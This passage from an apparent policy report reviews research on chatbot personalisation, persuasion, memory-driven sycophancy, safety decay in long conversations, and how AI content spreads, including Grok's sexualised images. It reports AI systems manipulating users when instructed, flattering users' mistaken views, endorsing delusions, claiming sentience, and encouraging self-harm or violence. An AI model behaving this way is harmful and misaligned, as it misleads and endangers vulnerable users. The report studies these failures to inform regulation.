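Other disagreements arise because researchers define personalisation differently. According to a summary in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political ads matched to a reader's personality were more persuasive than unmatched ads, though the effect on any individual was small. Hackenburg and colleagues used opinions and demographic details, not personality tests, so their result does not rule out a gain from richer psychological data.

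The measured effect of personalisation also depends on the comparison message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one study, but appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. An experiment that compares well-matched and badly matched messages will therefore show a large effect of personalisation even if tailoring gains nothing over a decent generic message.

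Several other studies found that personalisation had an effect close to zero. Argyle et al. (2025) found that microtargeted messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. They found the same for interactive messages, which conflicts with the gain from conversation in the far larger UK experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment during the Polish presidential election in which removing personalisation made no difference. It also describes a study of environmental behaviour in which simulated users responded strongly to personalised chatbots but real people did not. The evidence is still thin. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tested personalisation.

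Even a model with no stored data about a user can tailor its responses to what the user says in conversation. The same survey reports that dialogues in which GPT-4 answered each participant's own conspiracy theory cut belief in it by about 21%, and the effect persisted two months later. The participants had supplied the relevant information themselves, so a limit on stored data would not have kept it from the model. The 0.43 points in the UK experiments is probably what stored data adds once a conversation is under way.

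### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

These figures don't distinguish good arguments from tricks. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health.

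Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 and then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards. The cards also presented only one side, so the comparison isolates what conversation adds to slanted information. The model had a hidden goal in both chat conditions. One system prompt instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques, while the other left the method open but instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants chose whether to act on their opinion, first in principle and then with money.

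The model used manipulative techniques when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between domains and countries, so success in shifting views on public policy is a poor guide to success in influencing savings decisions, and a British result may not hold in India. How often the model used manipulative techniques also did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed.

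The lack of a strong link between the number of manipulative phrases and their effect on people is inconvenient for regulators, because counting phrases is cheaper than running experiments with thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues had noted that a strong link would have allowed developers to use the count as a test before release. They would still count the phrases because they consider an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrong even when it fails. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a count of phrases could not establish either.

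### How a chatbot remembers

Persistent memory comes from separate software and does not change the model itself. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems work. A language model reads a conversation and extracts short statements. The product Mem0 stores these statements as plain text, while Zep stores them as a network of linked facts and MemOS adds labels such as a time period. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves statements that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt.

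Suppose a man tells a chatbot that parents have every right to read their children's diaries, and the chatbot spends several messages explaining why his daughter might see it differently. The extraction step may keep only "User believes parents have a right to read their children's diaries". If he asks a month later whether he owes her an apology, the model would then receive his opinion but none of the objections to it.

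Bensal and colleagues, at the AI company Writer, built a benchmark called MIST to measure this effect. They took 598 questions in science, medicine and everyday morality, and had a language model invent a plausible misconception for each. Two more copies of a language model then acted out a conversation in which the user expressed that misconception. The tested model answered the original question with no context, with the full transcript, or with the memories that one of the three systems had extracted. The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

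On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases with the full transcript. With extracted memories, it switched in 41.2% (Mem0), 34.3% (MemOS) and 18.1% (Zep). Its accuracy with Mem0 fell to 55.7% on questions with two possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the transcript to 40.2% with Mem0, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. The effect was much smaller in science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, presumably because the user's opinion has less influence when the model has learned the right answer well.

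The transcript contained the same misconception, so exposure to a wrong opinion can't explain the effect. The researchers attribute most of it to extraction, which keeps what the user thought and drops the rest. When the chatbot in the original conversation criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's, which seems to preserve more of the chatbot's side, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

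The wording around the memories also contributed. When a prompt introduced the complete chat as stored memories, models switched answers on 21.4% of the moral questions, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt.

These conversations were invented, with a mistake planted in each, so the rates do not indicate how often real users get bad answers, but they do show that the problem is fixable. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions cut Mem0's rate on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly reduced ordinary recall. Replacing the extracted statements with a short prose summary of both sides cut the rate to 12.8% and slightly improved recall. Bensal and colleagues caution that their summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old and would probably get worse as a history grows.

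### Memory and agreement in real use

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, started with real conversations from 38 American students, who used a study chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In all ten, the forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

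The table shows how often each model gave sycophantic answers without any context, and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model received a student's full chat history or a memory profile distilled from it.

| Model | No context | Full chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
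| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

For the first three models, the short profile had a far larger effect than the long history it came from, as in MIST. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile matters more than the personal details. Neither the students' gender and politics nor how accurately the model could describe their personality made a significant difference. Even unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

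The results were different for political questions. The students rated how closely two models' explanations of policy matched their own views. A chat history made no difference on average. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved closer to the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Giving a model data about a voter's politics may therefore do more to make it repeat the voter's opinions than to help it change them.

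The sample was small and included only students. The researchers also had to build their own memory system because companies do not offer their chatbots' memory through the API.

Much of this work does not account for the fact that agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by counting only unwarranted agreement. The team at Meta wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented people and noted whether the claim in each deserved agreement. Fourteen models answered every message under 13 conditions, which combined a one-paragraph profile (the right person's, somebody else's, or none) with a long earlier conversation (personal, technical, mixed, or none).

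Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 points. Another person's profile barely changed it, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Personal conversation without a profile raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the conversation was another person's. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the total increase shrank to 2.42 points. The effect was the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

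These results conflict with others on whether the content of a profile matters. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of the sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, and most questions that drew sycophancy did so with most of the profiles tried. The results may differ because Meta's messages were written to fit a particular person, so a stranger's profile had no bearing on them. If any plausible profile is enough, banning chatbots from storing particular categories of data would not help much.

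Correcting the stored data may not help much either. In *Memadapter* (2026), memories that were both accurate and relevant cut models' overall accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that all three models it tested were less accurate and more sycophantic when the memory pointed to a wrong answer. *OP-Bench* (2026) also covers assistants that confirm a "memory" their records do not contain, which users might find hard to notice.

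### Models that resist

Memory does not make every model more sycophantic. In the experiment with students, GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the full history or the profile. Llama 4 Scout did not respond to the profile either, though Jain and colleagues think it may have written poor profiles. They also discarded 38% of its trials with full histories because the output was gibberish. In Meta's experiment, all 14 models became more agreeable with the right profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

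Resistance in one test does not guarantee resistance in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same series as the nearly immune Opus, adopted stored misconceptions in 40.2% of the moral questions in MIST. The memories in MIST stated the person's opinion on the exact point in question, rather than describing the person as a profile does.

The effects of personalization also depend on the role a deployer assigns to the model. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personal context generally led to more emotional validation and hedging. It also made models acting as advisers challenge users' assumptions more, while those acting as social peers gave way more often when users pushed back. The adviser result seems to conflict with the students' experiment, where advice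 became more indulgent, but the two teams measured different things. A model can question an assumption in someone's message and still decline to tell him he behaved badly. The social peer result is discouraging for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as peers.

### What the evidence supports in a rule on personal data

On present evidence, persuasion is a weak reason to restrict personal data. Going by the UK experiments, a law forbidding political chatbots to tailor their arguments to a voter's file would remove about 0.4 of roughly 9 points of persuasive effect. It would not change the effects of post-training, instructions or the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a small effect can still matter across a large population. A campaign could also gain more from using the data to decide whom to contact, which their experiments did not test. Privacy is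 another good reason to keep such files away from campaigns. But a legislator worried about the persuasive power of chatbots would do better to look at what deployers instruct them to do and whether the chatbots' claims are true.

The evidence on agreement supports a rule much better, although these studies, too, measure only what chatbots write. *Tailored to you* (Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the one relevant trial of users' wellbeing, is mildly reassuring. It found that a personalised chatbot had no effect on social and emotional health, although chatbots that sought a relationship with the user did affect attachment.

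A rule that only limited the amount of stored data could backfire. In both MIST and the students' experiment, most models did worse with a few extracted lines than with the complete conversation, which contains far more personal information. Giving users the right to correct their records wouldn't solve the problem either, if accurate memories can mislead a model. The problem seems to depend on how the product selects the data and presents it to the model. A useful rule would therefore require the deployer, who chooses the memory system, to test the product with memory on and off, using cases in which the user is wrong.

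Such a test lets deployers choose the remedy. A deployer could store the chatbot's objections alongside the user's opinions, or follow Bhattacharjee and colleagues in leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which remembered details shaped an answer and letting them turn personalisation down. Limits on the use of what minors confide to a chatbot have a separate justification, since children's secrets deserve protection even if the chatbot never flatters them. For adults, a product built on Claude 4.6 Opus might pass with its memory unchanged, while the same product on GPT-4o Mini would probably need a different memory system or a different model.

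## Long conversations and heavy use

Persistent memory carries a few lines about a user from one conversation to the next. Within a single conversation the model gets far more, because the product sends it the whole exchange so far each time the user writes. A very long chat may lose its oldest messages, since models can only read so much text at once. By the four-hundredth message, the deployer's instructions are a tiny part of the input, and nearly all the rest is the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

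The model then writes a plausible continuation of that text. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are watching him, and the chatbot answers that his suspicion makes sense. The transcript now shows the assistant treating the surveillance as real, and another reply that does the same fits that text better than one that changes course. The man feels understood and adds more detail. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* and argue that ordinary warmth can drive it. Reassurance helps most worried people, but it can keep someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder checking and asking again, because each answer brings only temporary relief.

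Microsoft ran into a milder version of this problem in February 2023, a week after it opened its Bing chatbot to testers. The company reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies in a style Microsoft had not intended. It explained that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone.

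Developers have also done most of their safety testing, and probably most of their safety training, on short conversations. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, points out that most mental-health tests grade a single reply and that newer ones often stop after five exchanges, each a user message and its reply. Harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own safeguards.

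### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, by 19 people who were psychologically harmed by chatbot use, according to them or their families. A language model labelled each message for 28 behaviours, and on a sample its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 77.9% of the time. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

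Romantic messages from users and chatbots reinforced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. A romantic message from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues controlled for how far into the conversation the message came, but the direction of causation remains unclear. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who already intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to send them.

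In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Its responses to violent thoughts were worse, though the paper gives two different figures (17% and 33.3%) for how often it encouraged them. One man threatened to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge afterwards, take it with her beside him.

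These 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, and the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how common such spirals are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among ChatGPT users active in a given week, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to detect, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the distress.

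### DelusionEval

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the same logs for a more controlled test, *DelusionEval*. They took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave a model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and graded its reply. They then discarded that reply and gave the model the real transcript up to the user's next message. Every model therefore saw the same history, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

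To measure the effect of length, the team added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch, testing only GPT-5.4. Without the extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts. With 350 extra messages, it failed in 41.1%. The measure is strict because it counts every reply separately. If a chatbot urges someone to call a friend and then simply listens in its next reply, it scores one success and one failure.

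Across all the lengths tested, each extra 100 messages raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of expressing love or friendship by about 6, and lowered the rate at which it discouraged harm by about 4. Delusional behaviour here includes endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience or powers the chatbot lacks, and talking of cosmic awakening. Sycophancy showed no clear change. These estimates control for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way earlier in the conversation, so agreement that builds on itself can't be the whole explanation. Length seems to weaken the model's restraint in some other way too.

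The differences between models were much larger. The table shows results for the short stretches, without extra messages.

| Model | Replies with delusional behaviour | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 11.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 18.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 20.6% |
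| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.7% |

Model size explains little of this. GPT-5.4 Mini showed less delusional behaviour than the full-sized GPT-5.4, while the still smaller Nano showed slightly more. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than its small sibling, and a much larger Qwen model did worse than Qwen3.5-9B, at about 29%. Newer models were not reliably better either, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering cut its delusional behaviour by only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The larger Qwen model's reasoning often excused the behaviour, for example by treating the conversation as a role-play in which the model could be "alive".

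GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ by 34.7 points on delusional behaviour. At a rise of 4 points per 100 messages, GPT-5.4 would need nearly 900 extra messages to behave as badly as GPT-4o did in the short test. This estimate is rough because it extends a straight line far beyond the 400 messages tested. The most serious behaviour in the category is endorsing the user's delusion, which GPT-4o did in 36.7% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Most of what remained in GPT-5.4's score was mystical talk. The gap most likely comes from training, although OpenAI changed more than post-training between the two models.

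A model's sensitivity to conversation length may depend on its training. Morrin describes a 40-turn test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew, while the October version stayed much steadier. OpenAI puts the reliability of its October models in long conversations at over 95%. The newer GPT-5.4 failed in 30% to 41% of replies on DelusionEval, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's long conversations were requests for self-harm instructions, and GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in DelusionEval's short stretches either. Models evidently learn to refuse such instructions more easily than they learn to dissuade someone from self-harm.

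The rankings have limitations. OpenAI and Google helped to fund DelusionEval, and GPT-5.1 graded the replies, which might favor OpenAI's models over Grok or Gemini but would not explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The histories come from only 18 people, though the main comparisons between models held when the team left out any one person. Conversations with a model that pushes back early might also never reach the point where these transcripts begin.

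When the team had GPT-4o answer the old messages again, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Some of that drop was inevitable because the team had picked conversations in which the chatbot misbehaved. But the test left out the original products' system prompts, memory and longer conversation histories, so it may understate the delusional behaviour users encountered.

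### Length and pressure

DelusionEval varies conversation length and keeps the final exchange the same. In most other experiments, a simulated user pushes harder as the conversation goes on, so length and pressure increase together.

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 such conversations in a test called SIM-VAIL. They combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as wanting permission for something risky, and ran each combination three times with each of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and each conversation lasted at most ten turns. Another language model rated how concerning each reply was. Ratings generally rose from turn to turn, and fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. But in some conversations they jumped after the first reply and stayed high, and in others they rose and then fell.

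The models again differed a great deal, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 receiving the lowest (best) ratings and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models did better than older ones except in the Grok series. The gaps depended on the user. Grok behaved much like the others towards a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder but far worse towards one with mania. Claude's good result deserves some caution because Claude also wrote the users' messages.

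Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, come closer to separating the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of pressure from the user. They created 50 virtual patients and had each one talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns, stopping when the chatbot first crossed a boundary, such as by promising that nothing could go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist, or presenting itself as the person's main support. In one version the patient followed a script that escalated slowly, and in the other the patient read each reply and exploited any weakness in it.

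The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of the scripted conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. On average, the first crossing came after 9.21 turns with the script and 4.64 turns with the adaptive patient. About half of the crossings were false certainty, such as telling an anxious person that he will definitely be fine. So a skilled or desperate user can get a chatbot to cross a boundary in about half as many turns as an unhurried one.

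The 87.3% does not by itself prove that safeguards erode. A chatbot with a constant 10% chance of slipping at every turn would also slip in about 87% of 20-turn conversations, but its first slip would come at about turn 7 on average. The observed average of 9.21 means that the chance rose during the conversation, which could be because safeguards eroded or because the script got harder.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) compared different simulated users in conversations of the same length, 34 turns. Some imitated real Reddit posters from forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and others imitated posters who never discussed mental health. Language resembling those forums became more common over the conversations with the first group, but stayed level or declined with the second. The increase was substantially smaller when the chatbot's replies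 took account of the current level of such language. The classifier that measured this language was trained on forum membership, so it partly detects the topic, and a simulated user can't become ill. Still, the result suggests that a long chat about cooking carries little of this risk, which is a problem for any rule that counts only messages or minutes.

### What trials of daily use can show

Logs and simulations can't establish whether heavy use makes people worse off. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more dependence on the chatbot and less time with others.

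That result is a correlation inside a randomised trial, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a small daily minimum. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how participants would have fared over four weeks without one. It does give causal evidence about what the researchers assigned, and those effects were mixed. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly raised loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The later trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found that relationship-seeking chatbots affected attachment, is also evidence about the kind of chatbot.

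A trial testing the effects of heavy use would have to assign how much each participant uses a chatbot. Asking people to talk to one for four hours a day would be hard to justify, but limiting some heavy users and not others would be much easier to justify. Companies already have the means to do this, since several have imposed limits or reminders on their own products.

### Limits that companies set themselves

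In February 2023, soon after warning about sessions of 15 or more questions, Microsoft capped Bing chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, announcing the limits in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. Microsoft's data suggested that the cap would inconvenience few people, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

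Testers objected to the cap anyway. In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft said it was raising the cap to six turns a session and 60 a day because many users wanted longer chats back. By June the cap had reached 30 turns a session and 300 a day, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). Microsoft's announcements give no measurement of how the cap changed Bing's replies, though clearing the conversation's text must remove whatever damage it was doing.

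A session cap suits a search engine better than a companion chatbot. Half of the conversations in the Stanford chat logs had 14 messages or fewer, so a cap of 30 turns would not have affected them. Cheng and colleagues' adaptive patients needed fewer than five turns on average. Heavy users can also carry a relationship across sessions. One person in the Stanford logs had the chatbot write a ritual message that preserved its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another. Persistent memory now does some of this automatically.

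A daily cap would have affected these people more. They and their chatbots exchanged about 20,600 messages per person on average, which would have taken over 200 days under Microsoft's original limit of 50 turns a day. But a daily cap may cut someone off at the worst moment. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. Research on crisis lines suggests that people often improve during supported contact and that unplanned disconnections can interrupt that improvement. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's cut-off does the same harm, but the risk is a good reason to hand people over to human help before the limit takes effect.

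OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced a gentler measure, reminders during long sessions. A pop-up asks whether "this is a good time for a break", and one of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting". OpenAI gave no figures on whether people stop, come back sooner or feel any better. The company could easily find out by showing the reminder in a random half of long sessions. Until someone runs such a test, there is little evidence for or against the similar reminders that some laws now require.

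OpenAI has published more about its attempts to keep the model itself reliable in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes in which a specially trained model records earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The summaries preserve warning signs, whereas the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested kept a user's mistakes and dropped the chatbot's objections.

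In OpenAI's tests, the summaries and the accompanying training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs appeared in separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52% respectively. These are relative improvements on deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, which could lead ChatGPT to treat a crime novelist as dangerous. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

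The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A user who becomes convinced over several weeks that he is a prophet, but never mentions violence or death, would presumably never trigger one.

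## Distribution channels and reach

Long conversations harm people one at a time, in private. Propaganda, scam adverts and spam have to reach an audience first, and their total harm is roughly a product:

*total harm = items produced × average views per item × average harm per view*

AI has made content cheap to produce, but the channel (a feed, a search engine, an advertising market) largely determines how many people see each item. Suppose a political operator pays for 1,000 posts and 50 people see each one, for a total of 50,000 views. With a language model, the same money might buy 100,000 posts. At 50 views each, those would get 5 million views, but people don't read a hundred times as much when a hundred times as much is written. If the network's ranking system shows the extra posts to almost nobody, the average may fall to half a view per post, leaving the total at 50,000.

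### Deezer's AI tracks

Music streaming shows how much production and reach can differ. The Paris-based service Deezer runs a tool that detects tracks made entirely by AI. Deezer (2025) reported receiving over 30,000 of them a day in September 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* gives 60,000 for January 2026 and nearly 75,000 for April, when they made up 44% of all new tracks. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

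The 1% to 3% of streams that go to AI tracks overstates how much people listen to them. According to HotHardware's *AI‑Generated Music Surges to 44% of New Uploads on Deezer*, Deezer classes up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks as fraudulent because bots play them. If the 1% to 3% includes those plays, people listening to AI tracks could account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's own policy may partly explain why AI tracks get few streams. AlternativeTo's *Deezer says 44% of daily uploads are AI-generated* reports that the company labels these tracks and keeps them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. But the 44% is a share of new uploads, while the share of streams covers the whole catalogue, including decades of old hits, and most new songs by humans presumably find few listeners too. Demand may also be low. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head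 of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team found no sign that AI music was a new genre or appealed to a younger generation, and he considers much of it spam.

Deezer's detector recognises only the output of certain generators, so the 1% to 3% figure excludes any AI music the detector misses. On Spotify, some AI bands collect millions of streams without telling listeners how they made the music, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). A few AI acts can evidently find an audience, but AI music as a whole has not found one on Deezer, and the company's figures can't show how much of that is due to its ban on recommending such music.

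### The price of persuading one person

Political campaigns pay for reach directly, which makes its cost easier to see. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for computing. Assuming these conversations were as persuasive as those in their survey experiments, which shifted about 5 people in 100, the researchers estimated a cost of $74 per person persuaded. When they offered people $1 to take part, the estimate fell to $53, and their lowest estimate was $48.

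They compared the chatbot with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip, which on their assumptions persuade only about 1 viewer in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 showings, a price from the 2024 US election, that is $100 per person persuaded, so the chatbot looks somewhat cheaper. But the ranking depends on the price of the adverts. Google's figures for unskippable YouTube adverts are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings, which by the same formula gives $5 to $16 per person persuaded, well below every estimate for the chatbot. Advertising costs more in an American election season, so $50 may be the right price there, but not necessarily elsewhere.

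Computing accounts for only about $1 of the $74. Nearly all the rest pays for getting someone to open the chat, so free models would save the campaign little. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000 of them. A chatbot would need about 420,000 conversations to persuade as many, and the price of each would probably rise once the people most willing to argue with a machine had done so. The survey results may also not apply to people who click on an advert. Campaigns may also lose goodwill. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a human campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them to change their opinion, and describes a penalty for using AI as well as one for trying to persuade.

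By contrast, a company that slanted the answers of a chatbot that already has users would pay nothing for reach and about $1 in computing per person persuaded, assuming the same effect. That assumption is generous, because people also use chatbots for things unrelated to politics, such as finding recipes. Still, a popular assistant would be the cheapest means of mass persuasion, and a rule about campaign spending would not cover it.

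### Is there enough demand for more falsehood?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that an increased supply of false stories from generative AI will change little. They reasoned that such stories were abundant long before generative AI, that most people see few of them, and that the minority who seek them out already find plenty. The Deezer figures fit this argument, as does the earlier finding that AI companies saw little sign of people sharing content from the influence operations they had uncovered.

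The argument works less well where someone can buy reach. People don't look for scam adverts, but the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of them on Facebook and Instagram, which produced billions of impressions in the EU. That is on the order of a thousand impressions per advert, so the number of adverts matters a great deal. Some use AI-generated content that makes public figures appear to have profited from an investment. The Commission faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, often automatically. It does not estimate the share of adverts made with AI, and Meta can still contest the findings.

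Demand also matters little when the victim is the person in the picture. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, or about one in six women members. Manipulated images were live for eight of the 50, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier app beside a member's biography or portrait. Many of the rest appeared only as traces in a search index, and some of the indexed pages may never have existed.

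Most of these sites are small, and many are offshore. A page with few visitors can still do serious damage if it comes up whenever an employer or neighbour searches for the woman's name. Making the picture is also a wrong in itself, so for sexual images the formula needs an extra term for harm per item, regardless of views. UK criminal law already covered sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent, and since 6 February 2026 it has also covered creating or requesting one without consent.

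### Grok's public replies

xAI built Grok as a general chatbot. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* points out that X gave it a much wider audience by embedding a version in the social network. Users could call on Grok under someone else's post, and its answer, including any images, appeared as a public reply. In late 2025, people began asking it to undress the women and children in photographs people had posted.

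On 22 January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the same organisation's research for 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, under 1% of the total. These figures count images, not views, so they supply only one term of the formula. "Sexualised" is also a wider category than "illegal", and regulators have written only that some of the images "may amount to" crimes.

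X first responded by warning its users. At the start of January, its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In the second week of January, X limited the Grok account's image tool to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

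After these changes, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images on request, even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### What came from the model and what from the channel

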